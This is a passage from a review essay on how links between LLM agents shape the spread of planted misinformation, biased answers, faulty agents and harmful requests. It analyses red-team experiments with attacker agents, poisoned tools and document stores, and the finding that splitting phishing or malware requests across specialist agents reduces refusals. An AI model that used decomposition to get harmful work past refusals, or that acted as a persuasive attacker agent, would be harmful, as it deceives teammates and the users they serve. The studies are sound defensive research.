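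Two pairs of layouts isolate the effect of adding links. Joining the ends of the chain turns it into the ring. The new link gives the attacker a second listener, which also has one honest peer. On facts, the ring finished six points below the chain. In the first version of their paper, Yu and colleagues note that the agent receiving this link was about 10 points less accurate than at the far end of the chain. The ring finished 13 points lower with Haiku and four points lower on commonsense, but there was no real difference on mathematics.

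Adding five links to the hub with ring turns it into the complete network. The attacker is already linked to every other agent, so all five new links connect honest agents, and each honest agent now has four honest peers instead of two. If the reconstruction is right, denser communication protected the team here. Accuracy in the complete network was 13.6 points higher on facts, 4.7 on commonsense, 1.1 on mathematics and 9.4 on facts with Haiku.

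Exposure and dilution together may also explain why the ring and the complete network lost nearly the same amount on facts, although one has six links and the other fifteen. The attacker supplies half of the messages that two agents receive in the ring, and a fifth of the messages that all five other agents receive in the complete network. Averaged over the five other agents, its share is 0.20 in both networks. One would expect similar losses if agents divide their attention among the messages they read.

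The tree does worse than its average share suggests. A likely reason is that each of its three outermost agents has only one neighbour, so once that neighbour adopts the false claim, the outer agent has no other neighbour to contradict it. The average share counts only what agents hear directly from the attacker, not the errors that other agents pass on.

Yu and colleagues also tested moving the attacker, and the results give the explanation mixed support. In the hub with ring, moving it from the hub to the ring reduced the accuracy loss on commonsense from 10.6 points to 7.0, as expected. In the tree, moving it from the root to the left child should have increased the loss, because that child probably has two agents below it that receive messages from no one else, but the loss fell slightly, from 5.7 points to 4.6. In the chain, moving the attacker from the end to second place also left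 one honest agent with no honest peer, yet final accuracy was two points higher. These runs look noisy, since accuracy in that chain jumped five points between two consecutive turns, but they are the study's only direct test of position.

### More attackers, more honest agents

A second attacker lowered accuracy far more in the complete network than in the chain. On facts, accuracy fell by a further 22 points in the complete network, to 58.50%, and by three points in the chain. On mathematics with five attackers, the one remaining honest agent in the complete network was right 44.25% of the time, compared with 89.38% with no attackers. Yu and colleagues conclude that extra attackers do more damage in more connected networks.

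The experimental setup probably favours the chain. In the published transcripts with two attackers, the attackers are always the two lowest-numbered agents. If the researchers also numbered the chain from one end, the second attacker stood between the first and the honest agents, so only one honest agent heard from an attacker, and its other peer was honest. Adding more attackers from that end would not change this until the fifth, when the last honest agent's only neighbour would be an attacker. In the complete network, each additional attacker reaches every remaining honest agent and replaces one of that agent's honest peers.

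The same numbering explains why the complete network lost most of its advantage over the hub with ring, which fell from 13.6 points to 1.5 on facts. The complete network's five extra links all connected honest agents when the only attacker was at the hub, but once there was a second attacker on the ring, two of them carried its messages to agents that would not otherwise have received them.

Dilution therefore protects a dense network only when there are few attackers. A designer who expects at most one bad agent might reasonably add links so that every agent can compare several answers. But if several agents could go wrong together, perhaps because they share a model or a poisoned source, the same links can expose each agent to several wrong answers at once.

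Adding honest agents seems more useful than Yu and colleagues suggest. They tested five, seven and nine honest agents against one attacker on the factual questions. Accuracy was 78.17%, 83.94% and 82.57% in the tree, and 75.03%, 74.88% and 71.1% in the star. They conclude that larger teams bring little safety and may even reduce it.

The paper's starting values for the tree and the star appear to come from the wrong layouts. In the main results, 78.17% is the ring's accuracy and 75.03% is the tree's. The correct starting values are 75.03% for the tree and 66.80% for the star, which also fits the paper's description of 74.88% as the star's peak. From these values, adding two honest agents raised accuracy by about eight or nine points, and adding two more lowered it by one to four. The star's gain is hard to attribute to dilution, though, because each outer agent in a hub with a ring has three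 peers regardless of the ring's size.

### When every message reaches the final answer

Yu and colleagues measured what each honest agent concluded. In more realistic tasks, several agents contribute to one result, and the links between them may matter less if one agent reads all the contributions at the end.

*Goal-Aware Identification and Rectification of Misinformation in Multi-Agent Systems* tests this kind of team on MISINFOTASK, a set of 108 tasks such as planning how to bring more renewable energy into a national grid. Each team had three to six agents. The researchers planted false arguments in one agent's instructions, in the output of a tool, or in a document store all the agents could search. GPT-4o then scored how closely the team's final output matched the goal of the misinformation, on a scale from 0 to 10. Across the models and injection methods they tested, the misinformation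 raised the average score from 1.28 to 4.71 and reduced the share of tasks completed successfully from 87.47% to 67.70%.

Using DeepSeek-V3, the researchers then compared a two-way chain, a complete network and a network that a planning agent designed for each task. Misinformation did significant harm in all three. A sparse chain therefore isn't enough to protect a team, but density may still make a difference.

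Three features of this setup probably weaken the effect of topology. After the last round, a concluding agent reads the whole team's messages and actions and writes the final answer, so a false claim can reach it even if the first agent in a chain never passes the claim on. When the false arguments are in the shared document store, any agent that searches it may find them without hearing from a neighbour. Agents also choose whom to message, so many of the links in a complete network may never be used.

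Results by task type also qualify the finding that facts are the easiest target. With GPT-4o-mini, the model Yu and colleagues used, tasks involving factual checks and comparisons had the lowest misinformation score under attack (3.48), while conceptual explanations had the highest (5.58). These scores measure the final output of a long task, so they are not directly comparable with accuracy on true-or-false statements, but they make it unsafe to assume that reasoning tasks generally resist misinformation.

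### Errors and correct answers travel the same links

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, avoid the problem of a fixed attacker position by forcing each agent in turn to make an error. They also measure how well a network spreads a correct answer from one agent to the rest, which Yu and colleagues do not.

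Each team consisted of six GPT-3.5 agents with different roles, answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects. Messages travelled one way, and each agent waited for the agents upstream to answer before it did. Even in the complete network, therefore, the first agent read no other agent's answer and the last read five.

To test how errors spread, the researchers collected 500 questions that the team had answered correctly. They rewrote one agent's instructions so that it gave a wrong answer, and recorded whether the team's final answer flipped from right to wrong. They began with the complete network and removed links at random until only a chain remained. To test how correct information spreads, they used 500 questions that the team had got wrong, gave one agent the right answer, and added links to the chain until the network was complete.

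Errors had the greatest effect in the complete network and up to 19% less in the chain. Correct answers also had more effect in the complete network, 10.5% more than in the chain. Accuracy on ordinary questions was highest in networks between these two extremes, which had enough links to spread correct answers but fewer links to spread errors than the complete network.

These percentages refer to a weighted score and probably understate the change in flips, because a flip counts for less when the agent has more links. If interfering with an agent flips the final answer, that agent scores 1 divided by the square root of its number of links. Otherwise it scores 0. The division is meant to offset the greater influence of well-connected agents, and the reported score is the average over all agents. In the complete network, where each agent has five links, a flip counts for 1/√5 = 0.45. In the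 chain, it counts for 1 at either end and 0.71 for the agents in between, which have two links each.

Suppose that all agents are equally likely to cause a flip, and that degree counts both incoming and outgoing links. If the chain and the complete network had equal flip rates, the chain's score would be 0.80/0.45 = 1.8 times the complete network's. Its score is instead 19% lower, so its harmful flip rate must be about 45% of the complete network's. With the same correction, its helpful flip rate is about 50% of the complete network's. On these rough assumptions, the chain blocks bad and good answers nearly equally.

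This helps explain why a moderate number of links can do best, though the best number must depend on how often agents are wrong. Blocking half of all influence mostly loses useful information if errors are rare, but it might be worthwhile if they are common. Shen and colleagues recommend dense links around accurate agents and sparse links around error-prone ones, which requires knowing which agents are accurate.

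Links can also help when a team has no attacker. Yu and colleagues found that honest discussion in the hub with ring raised accuracy on commonsense questions from 63.78% to 66.67%, the largest gain of any layout. With an attacker at the hub, the same layout had the largest loss. Honest discussion improved accuracy on mathematics in all five layouts, by up to 2.5 points. On factual questions it slightly reduced accuracy in every layout, by at most 1.7 points, so honest mistakes did not spread widely in any team.

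### Choosing the links for each question

Shen and colleagues base a design method on their advice, called EIB-Learner (Error-Insight Balanced Learner). It chooses a new set of links for each question, based on the question's text and a description of each agent's role.

A language encoder turns these texts into a list of numbers for each agent. Two graph neural networks then process the team separately, updating each agent's numbers by combining them with those of its neighbours. One assumes that the agents form a chain and represents how errors are contained. The other assumes that every agent is linked to every other and represents how correct information spreads. Each produces a score between 0 and 1 for every pair of agents.

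A small additional network weights each set of scores according to the question. The blended score for a pair of agents becomes the probability of a link between them, and EIB-Learner draws the links at random from these probabilities. During training on 40 or 60 questions, it receives a reward when the team's final answer is correct, which makes sets of links that led to correct answers more likely.

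The graph networks receive feedback only on whether the team got the answer right, not on which agents make errors or which others accept them. The labels "error suppression" and "insight propagation" therefore describe what the designers intended more than anything they have measured inside the system.

Shen and colleagues tested the method with teams of four to six GPT-4o agents on six benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics and programming. A separate agent summarised the discussion and gave the final answer. Average accuracy was as follows.

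| System | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single GPT-4o | 80.80% |
| Complete network | 82.16% |
| Tree | 83.43% |
| Chain | 84.53% |
| Random network | 85.33% |
| Debate | 87.53% |
| G-Designer, an earlier method for choosing links | 90.04% |
| EIB-Learner | 91.38% |

The complete network did worst of the teams, even without an attacker. On GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems, it scored 80.10%, below the single model's 82.30% and the chain's 88.30%. Yu and colleagues, however, found that the complete network did well on problems from the same source. They averaged the answers of individual agents after many two-way exchanges, while Shen and colleagues used one-way messages and a summariser. Either difference could explain the conflicting results. Debate, in which agents usually read one another's answers over several rounds, beat all four fixed networks, which is another reason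 to doubt that the complete network did poorly because of its density.

Some of these differences are not meaningful. The MMLU test here had only 153 questions, so the chain's lead over the complete network is one question, and EIB-Learner's lead over G-Designer is three. In a separate test on 1,000 MMLU questions with GPT-3.5, the chain beat the complete network by 1.5 to 2.4 points for teams of five, seven and nine agents. With nine agents, the complete network cost about twice as much to run.

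For ordinary questions with no attacker, spreading good information seems to have contributed more to EIB-Learner's accuracy than containing errors did. Removing the graph network based on dense communication lowered average accuracy across three benchmarks from 91.08% to 87.51%, while removing the one based on the chain lowered it to 89.31%.

In another experiment, Shen and colleagues inserted an adversarial prompt into one agent. EIB-Learner lost 1.24% of its accuracy, while the simplest layouts, the chain and the tree, lost up to 11.8%. This is hard to reconcile with their earlier finding that the chain resists errors best. However, the two tests used different models. The earlier test also averaged over errors at every position in the network, whereas a single attacked agent in a one-way chain may have no later agent to correct it.

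## Why do chains and stars look safe in some experiments and weak in others?

Yu and colleagues compared five layouts and found that, with one attacker, honest agents stayed most accurate on facts in the chain. Shen and colleagues also found that errors did the least harm in a chain. Chains did worst in two other experiments. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, found that one faulty agent lowered the average score of linear teams, which are chains, by 23.72 on a scale from 0 to 100. Flat teams, in which all agents talk to one another, lost 10.54, and hierarchical teams lost 5.51. Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupting Ties*, planted biased answers in teams of five and found that these changed more decisions in chains and rings than in complete networks and partial meshes.

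Results for stars vary just as much, with the star being the worst layout in one experiment and barely reacting in another. Much of the disagreement arises because experiments use the same names for different systems.

### Six teams with different jobs

Huang and colleagues took six existing systems, ran them on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o (both old models), and sorted them into three structures.

| Structure | System | Agents | Faulty agent | Agent that gives the final answer |
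|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | MetaGPT | 5 | Code engineer | Test engineer |
| Linear | Self-collaboration | 3 | Coder | Tester |
| Flat | Camel | 2 | Assistant | "User" agent |
| Flat | SPP | 2 to 5 | Programmer | AI assistant |
| Hierarchical | MAD, a debate system | 3 | Debater | Judge |
| Hierarchical | AgentVerse | 4 | Solver | Critic |

The researchers made an agent faulty either by rewriting its instructions so that it slipped in errors that others would find hard to notice, or by intercepting its messages and putting mistakes into a fifth of the lines. The teams of agents wrote programs, solved arithmetic puzzles with hidden traps, translated ambiguous sentences and judged which of two chatbot answers was better.

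These systems differ in much more than how their agents are linked. In the linear teams, only one agent writes the program, so if the tester misses a mistake, there is no other version to use instead. In the debate system, two agents answer the same question and a judge reads both answers. Huang and colleagues credit the hierarchical teams' resilience to a higher-level agent that sees several versions of the answer. That advantage comes from duplicated work, so a pipeline with two independent coders might have it too.

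Camel can't be used to compare topologies, because two linked agents form a chain, a star and a complete network at once. The systems also differed in their tasks: Self-collaboration and SPP only wrote programs, while both hierarchical systems did all four tasks. Faulty agents hurt programming most, with a loss of 22.56 compared with 4.70 for translation. This difference in tasks may have made the linear and flat teams look worse, depending on how the averages were weighted.

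Some teams improved when the researchers injected errors. With GPT-3.5, the debate system's score for judging chatbot answers rose by up to 12.1%. A debate may benefit from having an error to argue against, but gains like this also reduce the hierarchical teams' average loss. The experiment is good evidence that a team needs a second opinion on work that can go wrong, but it only weakly supports conclusions about the shape of the team's network.

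### A pipeline and a conversation are both called chains

In a pipeline, which is one kind of chain, each agent reads only its predecessor's answer and replies once, and the last agent answers for the team. The linear teams above are roughly pipelines.

In Yu and colleagues' chain experiment, the agents answered alone and then talked with their neighbours for ten rounds. The attacker was at one end of the chain, and the score was the honest agents' average accuracy.

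An error near the end of a chain leaves most agents right but spoils the team's final answer. The chain can therefore look safe when researchers average results over all agents, and weak when they score only the final answer.

This distinction doesn't explain Shen and colleagues' result, because their chain was a pipeline too. Their result probably reflects the complete network they compared it with, where later agents read every earlier answer, including the faulty one, before giving any of their own. In Chataigner and colleagues' complete network, all agents first answered alone and voted at the end. "Complete network" is therefore as ambiguous as "chain", and how the two rank depends on which version of each the researchers built.

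### One corrupted message in five networks

Chataigner and colleagues designed their experiment to isolate the effect of the links between agents. All five agents in a team ran on the same model, did the same task and saw the same information. They read a short profile of a person and answered a true-or-false question, with a justification of up to 50 words. Depending on the dataset, the question was whether the person earned more than $50,000, would reoffend within two years, or would return to hospital within 30 days. Each of the three datasets supplied 1,000 profiles, divided equally between men and women and between true and false cases.

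The researchers then replaced an agent's answer with a crude stereotype. The planted answer was "true" for every man and "false" for every woman, with a justification such as that women don't earn that much money. An agent was corrupted for one turn, and if it had another, it answered normally with the planted answer in its history. This attack is much weaker than one in which an agent argues for a falsehood in every round.

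The five networks worked as follows.

- In the complete network, all agents answered alone and then updated their answers twice, each time reading the other four. A majority vote decided.
- The partial mesh was the same, except that each agent read three others. (Five agents cannot each have exactly three two-way links, so at least some of the channels must have been one-way.)
- In the star, the centre answered first, the four outer agents answered after reading the centre, and the centre read all four and gave the final answer.
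- The chain was a pipeline, and its fifth agent gave the final answer.
- The ring was the same pipeline with one more step, in which the first agent read the fifth agent's answer, looked again at its own, and gave the final answer.

The partial mesh has three quarters of the complete network's channels, so comparing the two is a weak test of the effect of density. The large contrast is between networks whose agents each read several others and networks whose agents each read only one.

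The team ran each network with and without the planted answer and counted how often decisions differed, both for individual agents and for the final answer. They call this rate decision divergence. They also measured bias adoption, which is the share of decisions that changed towards the planted answer minus the share that changed away from it. If an agent changes 20 of 100 decisions, 15 towards the planted answer and five away from it, its divergence is 20% and its bias adoption is 10%.

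If an agent's own answers did not depend on gender, half of them would already match the planted answers. An agent that always followed the planted answers would then change only half of its decisions, so 50% is a natural benchmark for divergence.

The largest effects appeared with Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba. The researchers measured a fairness gap, the difference between men and women in how often the team recognised true cases. Planted answers widened this gap by up to 0.70 in the chain and 0.61 in the ring. The largest increase in the complete network was 0.25, with four of the five agents corrupted. Corrupting one to three agents changed few decisions in the complete network or the partial mesh. Corrupting four raised average divergence among agents to 12% in the complete network and 10% in the partial mesh.

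Divergence does not mean that the bias spread, though. Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B changed many decisions in chains and rings, but mostly away from the stereotype. Gemma-4-12B changed many in both directions, with almost no net movement. Qwen3-8B was the only model tested whose agents clearly adopted the bias. When the researchers instead planted random answers with neutral justifications, Qwen3-8B's divergence was often even higher, but the changes no longer favoured the stereotype. The chain therefore ranked last partly because any unexpected message easily disturbs it.

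Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Qwen3-8B in its thinking mode also gave different answers from run to run without any planted message, on up to 39% of decisions in the hospital data. For these models, only divergence beyond this run-to-run variation can count as an effect of the attack.

Whether a chain looks safe also depends on the measure used. Accuracy stayed fairly stable across the experiment, plausibly because the planted answer was right for exactly half of the profiles. If the researchers had measured only accuracy, as Yu and colleagues did, the chain in this experiment might have looked safe.

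### What each agent had read

The results for individual agents help separate the shape of the network from what that shape implies for each reader. The table gives the figures for Qwen3-8B, averaged over the three datasets.

| Agent whose decision changed | Corrupted messages it read | Earlier answer of its own | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second agent in the chain | 1 of 1 | No | 25% |
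| Third agent in the chain | 1 of 1 | No | 32% |
| Outer agents in the star | 1 of 1 | No | 27% |
| First agent in the ring, at its final turn | 1 of 1 | Yes | 14% |
| Centre of the star, at its final turn | 4 of 4 | Yes | 13.5% |
| Centre of the star, at its final turn | 1 to 3 of 4 | Yes | Almost none |

An outer agent in the star reacted much like an agent in the chain. Each read only one message, and that message was corrupted. The star's centre read four messages and barely reacted as long as at least one was honest. No vote protected it, because the centre alone gave the final answer. The number of honest messages an agent reads therefore seems to matter more than whether the network is a chain or a star, which agrees with the dilution by honest peers described in the previous section.

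Reading order also determines whether an agent has formed a view before it reads the error. In the table, agents with no earlier answer changed about twice as many decisions as agents that had one, even when every message they read was corrupted. Similarly, Chataigner and colleagues recommend that agents decide independently before any exchange, because they found that in the complete network, a planted answer had less lasting effect on the corrupted agent if that agent had already given a normal answer.

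Having already formed its own answer does not always protect an agent from influence. When the researchers corrupted the fourth agent in the ring, the first agent changed 28% of its final decisions, twice as many as when they corrupted the fifth, though it had its own answer in both cases. They attribute this to the fifth agent having restated the stereotype in subtler words, which were harder to recognise than the crude original.

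The agents' justifications make this plausible. The team read 57 cases in which the ring's first agent had been right about a person's income and then switched to the planted answer. For women, the agent often decided that the capital gains or education it had earlier cited as evidence of a high income were insufficient. For men, it began to accept evidence it had earlier found insufficient. In many of the cases about women, it explicitly rejected reasoning based on gender but still reversed its decision. An honest agent can thus make an error more persuasive by giving better reasons for it. This danger is greatest in a pipeline, where the next agent sees only the improved version.

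Longer pipelines still gave agents more chances to recover. Every agent also saw the original profile, so the effect of corruption generally faded from one agent to the next. Corruption near the end was more dangerous. For Gemma-4-26B-A4B in the chain, average divergence rose from 17% when the researchers corrupted the first agent to 30% when they corrupted the fourth. Part of this rise comes from the measure, which averages over all later agents. The average covers four agents at increasing distances when the first agent is corrupted, but only the agent that directly reads the corrupted output when the fourth is.

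### Whose answer counts

In the complete network and the partial mesh, the agents voted on the final answer, while in the star, the chain and the ring, one designated agent gave it. Comparing the final answers therefore mixes the effect of the links with the effect of the aggregation rule.

The figures for individual agents partly avoid this problem because they describe decisions before any vote. In the complete network and the partial mesh, few individual decisions changed when the researchers corrupted one to three agents, so the vote cannot fully explain why these networks were stable. The comparison with chains is still imperfect, because the average for a complete network includes the corrupted agents at later turns and covers agents that have answered before, while the average for a chain covers agents answering for the first time.

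With four corrupted agents in the partial mesh, Qwen3-8B's individual decisions in the last round changed 10% of the time, and the majority's decision changed 5% of the time. Voting halved the damage, but it would have helped more if the agents had all agreed before the attack and then changed their decisions independently. With five such agents, each with a 10% chance of changing its decision, three or more would change less than 1% of the time. Either the agents tended to change their decisions about the same people, or many votes were close before the attack. Both are likely when all the agents run on one model, because the same cases are difficult for all of them.

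The aggregation rule can change which position is most dangerous to corrupt, even if every link in the network stays the same. In the chain, the fifth agent gave the final answer, so corrupting the fourth was a direct attack on the result. If the team had instead taken a majority vote over all five answers, corrupting the fourth agent could not have changed the outcome whenever the first three agreed, because they already formed a majority. The first agent would then be the most dangerous one to corrupt, since its error could reach all the others before they answered.

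If a pipeline must end with one agent, such as the one that sends a payment, that agent should also have evidence other than its predecessor's answer. If a vote is possible, the early agents need the most protection or, better still, all agents should answer before reading one another's answers.

### How far one stubborn agent can pull a star

An agent's position matters most in a star, where one agent reads all the others and they all read it. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* analyses this case with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which sociologists developed to describe how people revise their opinions in groups. In each round, an agent's new belief is a weighted average of its starting belief, its current belief and its neighbours' beliefs. The weight on the starting belief is called stubbornness. Each agent divides a fixed amount of attention among its neighbours.

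Take six agents, one of which is fixed on a false claim. Let a belief of 1 mean full acceptance of the claim and 0 full rejection. The attacker always stays at 1, and the five honest agents start at 0. They give a weight of 0.2 to their initial view and split the rest equally between their current view and their neighbours:

new belief = 0.2 × initial belief + 0.4 × current belief + 0.4 × neighbours' average belief

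Each honest agent's initial belief is 0, so the first term vanishes. Once beliefs stop changing, the agent's new and current beliefs are the same number, x. If its neighbours' average belief is m, then x = 0.4x + 0.4m, which gives x = ⅔m.

If the attacker is the centre of a star, it is each outer agent's only neighbour, so the neighbour average is 1 and each outer agent settles at 0.67. Each approaches that value quickly, reaching 0.40 after one round and 0.56 after two.

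In a complete network, each honest agent has the attacker and four honest agents as neighbours, so

x = ⅔ × (1 + 4x) / 5

and x = 2/7, or 0.29.

If the attacker is an outer agent of the star, its claim must pass through the centre. Let c be the centre's belief and y the belief of the four honest outer agents. Then

c = ⅔ × (1 + 4y) / 5 and y = ⅔c

which gives c = 0.21 and y = 0.14. The average over the five honest agents is 0.15.

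In these results, the star is more vulnerable than the complete network if the attacker is at the centre, and less vulnerable if the attacker is any other agent. If the attacker is equally likely to be any of the six agents, the expected belief in the star is (0.67 + 5 × 0.15) / 6 = 0.24, slightly below the complete network's 0.29. An attacker at the centre of the star produces 0.67, more than twice the complete network's value, which is the same wherever the attacker is placed. The same ordering holds if agents give equal weight to their initial view, their current view and their neighbours. A randomly placed attacker then produces an average belief of 0.15 in the star and 0.17 in the complete network, while an attacker at the centre of the star produces 0.50.

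Adding honest agents helps everywhere except where the attacker is the hub.

| Attacker's position | Average honest belief, 6 agents | Average honest belief, 12 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of a star | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Any position in a complete network | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Outer agent of a star | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Random position in a star | 0.24 | 0.12 |

An attacker away from the centre can compensate by being persuasive. The paper derives how much attention it needs before its view accounts for more than half of the team's average opinion, counting the attacker as part of the team. With six agents and the weights used here, it needs more than a third of every honest agent's attention in a complete network, or more than 71% of the centre's attention if it is an outer agent in a star. An equal split would give it a fifth in either case. An attacker at the centre of a star exceeds half without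 being especially persuasive, because the outer agents listen to nobody else.

All of this depends on honest agents giving some weight to their initial view. If that weight is zero, a single attacker that never changes its view eventually persuades every agent connected to it, in any topology. The links then determine only how long this takes.

### Do language models behave like the model?

The researchers tested these predictions on six language models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-235B. Agents had to answer 100 commonsense questions and choose the right tool for each of 100 requests. They first answered alone, then talked for ten rounds, reporting in every round how likely they thought each option was. The researchers told the attacker to keep defending a randomly chosen wrong answer.

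The equation fit these reported beliefs closely, explaining between 85% and 98% of their variation, depending on the model and the task. When the researchers fitted it only to the rounds up to the seventh and used it to predict the last three, it still explained between 77% and 97%. However, beliefs usually settled in fewer than ten rounds, and settled beliefs are easy to predict. The researchers also estimated the weights from the same conversations they were trying to explain, so the close fit does not show that weights measured in a star would predict what the same agents do in a complete network.

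Attack success is a better test. The researchers took the questions that all honest agents answered correctly without an attacker, then measured the share of honest agents that started with the right answer and ended with a wrong one when the attacker was present. In teams of six, this share was 0.65 with the attacker at the centre of a star, 0.33 in a complete network and 0.24 with the attacker at the edge of a star. The equation predicts this order. The similarity to the numbers in the worked example means little, because the example measures degrees of belief rather than switched answers, and its weights were chosen for illustration.

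The paper concludes from these results that star networks have a lower safety margin than complete ones, which is right for the worst case, where the attacker is at the hub. For an attacker in a random position, the measured rates average (0.65 + 5 × 0.24) / 6 = 0.31 for the star, about the same as the complete network's 0.33. The random case also fits the paper's assumption that the attacker does not know the topology and so could not deliberately target the hub.

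As predicted, growing the team from four agents to eight also generally reduced attack success, but it helped least when the attacker was the hub. Honest agents told to be more persuasive and stubborn resisted better, though stubborn agents also find it harder to agree when one of them has a good reason to change the others' minds. The choice of model mattered as much as position. A highly persuasive attacker's success rate, averaged over the topologies, ranged from 0.49 for Ministral-3-14B, the smallest model, to 0.09 for GPT-OSS-120B.

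Other evidence suggests caution about opinion models in general. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, by Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues, tested a simpler model in which agents only average their own and their neighbours' current views. Twenty agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash discussed topics such as Bitcoin and veganism for 80 rounds, and a separate language model scored each message from "against" to "for". The averaging model predicted how quickly the agents would agree, and agreement came faster in denser networks. But the model failed to predict what they would agree on. Its typical error was 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it placed the final opinion in the right category (against, neutral or for) 32% of the time, no better than guessing.

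The agents drifted towards views that seemed to come from the language model itself. Groups that began mostly in favour of Bitcoin could end up against it, which is hard to explain by averaging their starting opinions, even if those opinions keep a permanent weight. The Friedkin–Johnsen model may have fitted its agents better because their starting views were the language model's own answers, while Yazici and colleagues assigned starting views by prompt. If so, agents throughout the network will resist a falsehood that contradicts what the language model has learned, and one that fits the language model's biases may spread even when the topology does little to help it.

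The star results in *Corrupting Ties* support the importance of the centre but not the equation's simple arithmetic. Corrupting the centre's opening answer changed 27% of the outer agents' decisions and 22% of the centre's final ones. Corrupting up to three of the four outer agents had almost no effect on Qwen3-8B, whereas in the equation, three corrupted outer agents would shift the centre's belief three quarters as far as four would. A true-or-false answer changes only when belief crosses a threshold, so a steady shift in belief could still produce a sudden jump in decisions. Or a single honest message might give an agent enough reason to keep its answer. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Some other models reacted more gradually as the number of corrupted outer agents grew.

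### Hubs that nobody designed

A designer who knows which agent is the hub can give it a better model, stricter instructions or more checks. That is harder when agents choose their own contacts. Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, let networks grow from four agents over 100 steps. At each step, some agents messaged others to try to persuade them to connect. Each receiver decided how many words, how many more rounds of conversation and how much reasoning effort to devote to the sender.

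Hubs formed, and they were not always the most capable agents. Agents assigned to explain answers generally gained more influence than those assigned to verify them, both when all agents ran on the same model and when the verifiers ran on a stronger model than the explainers. The agents best placed to catch an error therefore tended to end up at the edge of the network. The rules of the experiment encouraged hubs to some extent, because the kinds of agent that had already communicated more were more likely to be offered as candidates for new links. Receivers then added to that advantage through their own choices.

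The researchers next froze the networks and had agents answer 50 questions over five rounds of communication. They report that false claims spread faster and further from central agents than from peripheral ones, whose false claims often stayed contained, and that true evidence also spread further from central agents. This fits the star experiments, but the evidence is weak because the text gives no figures for the comparison. The caption of the chart it relies on also describes a different comparison, between networks with reliable agents at the centre and networks with unreliable agents there.

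Zhang and Krishnamurthy also varied the hubs' influence directly by weakening the links from explainers to verifiers. This made answers modestly more truthful in networks where the less reliable agents had been dominant, but less truthful where reliable agents had been dominant.

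## Do harmful instructions spread the way false claims do?

A false claim spreads only if the receiving agent believes it, while a harmful instruction has to get past the agent's refusal training, which teaches it to decline requests for things like fraud or malware. This training helps only if the agent can recognise the harm. For example, an agent would probably recognise the harm in a request to write a phishing email, but probably not in a request to click "Send".

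The links between agents can therefore matter in a new way, because they affect how much of a request each agent sees.

### Bias and toxic text

Yu and colleagues also tried to spread prejudice through the five layouts they had used for false facts. GPT-4o-mini agents judged whether each of 103 statements expressed a bias or stereotype, while one attacker argued for discriminatory views. After ten rounds, the honest agents' accuracy was 100% in four layouts and 99.81% in the ring (one wrong answer out of 515). The honest agents influenced the attacker more than it influenced them. Its accuracy rose from 4.7% to 22.8% in the complete network, where it read five honest agents, but never passed 10.9% in the tree, where it read two.

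These scores cannot be used to compare topologies, and the task was unusually easy. The question explicitly asked about bias, and every statement in the set seems to have been biased, so an agent that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. But when Chataigner and colleagues planted stereotypes as reasons for a decision about a particular person, agents running on Qwen3-8B often adopted them.

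To test harmful text, Yu and colleagues used GPT-3.5, which was easier to corrupt. They gave the agents harmful requests from an existing test set and corrupted five of the six agents in a complete network. On a scale from 0 to 1, OpenAI's moderation tool gave the corrupted agents' messages an average toxicity rating of 0.920 and the honest agent's messages 0.097. Its ratings for self-harm content were 0.359 for the corrupted agents and close to zero for the honest one.

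The honest agent had no honest peers, so dilution cannot explain its resistance. Yet five attackers in the same network had roughly halved a lone honest agent's accuracy on mathematics. The models and measures differ, but the contrast suggests that refusal training protects an agent from toxic text better than from plausible errors. Yu and colleagues credit the safety training of the individual models, but they call the effect "aggregation safety", which is an odd name because one agent showed the resistance alone.

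Yu and colleagues report the toxicity result only for the complete network, so it does not test the effect of topology. A low toxicity score shows only that the agent did not write toxic text. The agent might still have carried out a politely worded harmful request. Yu and colleagues describe the attackers' content as crude and suspect that a more deliberate attack could spread.

### One harmful request, several agents

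Dividing the work among agents can make a harmful request harder to recognise. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* with a malicious user who asks a team of honest agents for something harmful. They adapted three existing tests: 100 browser tasks such as phishing and fraud, 160 requests for malicious code, and 44 desktop tasks such as harassment and forging identity documents.

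Each team had four specialists. In the browser teams, one agent clicked, one filled in forms, one scrolled and one opened pages. In the coding teams, one agent designed the program, one wrote it, one reviewed it and one tested it. The researchers linked the specialists in three ways.

- In the star, a fifth agent, the orchestrator, read the user's request and sent instructions to the specialists.
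- In the chain, the specialists worked in a fixed order, each receiving the previous one's output.
- In the complete network, which the researchers call a mesh, any specialist could delegate to any other.

None of the agents' prompts mentioned safety, so any refusals came from the model's training. The researchers recorded whether the team refused while planning, refused while carrying out the work, took some harmful actions without finishing, or completed the harmful task. They also measured how many ordinary tasks each team completed. The table gives the results for GPT-4o as percentages, leaving out the unfinished harmful tasks.

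| Setting | Topology | Refused at planning | Refused at execution | Harmful task completed | Ordinary task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | Single agent | 75.0 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 92.9 |
| Browser | Star | 45.0 | 2.0 | 31.0 | 97.6 |
| Browser | Chain | 53.0 | 6.0 | 16.0 | 95.2 |
| Browser | Complete network | 78.0 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 81.0 |
| Code | Single agent | 84.4 | 2.5 | 9.4 | 58.0 |
| Code | Star | 25.6 | 31.9 | 17.5 | 48.0 |
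| Code | Chain | 8.1 | 26.2 | 42.5 | 56.0 |
| Code | Complete network | 33.1 | 26.9 | 20.6 | 54.0 |
| Desktop | Single agent | 68.2 | 9.1 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| Desktop | Star | 63.6 | 20.5 | 9.1 | 0.0 |
| Desktop | Chain | 65.9 | 11.4 | 15.9 | 0.0 |
| Desktop | Complete network | 70.5 | 9.1 | 13.6 | 0.0 |

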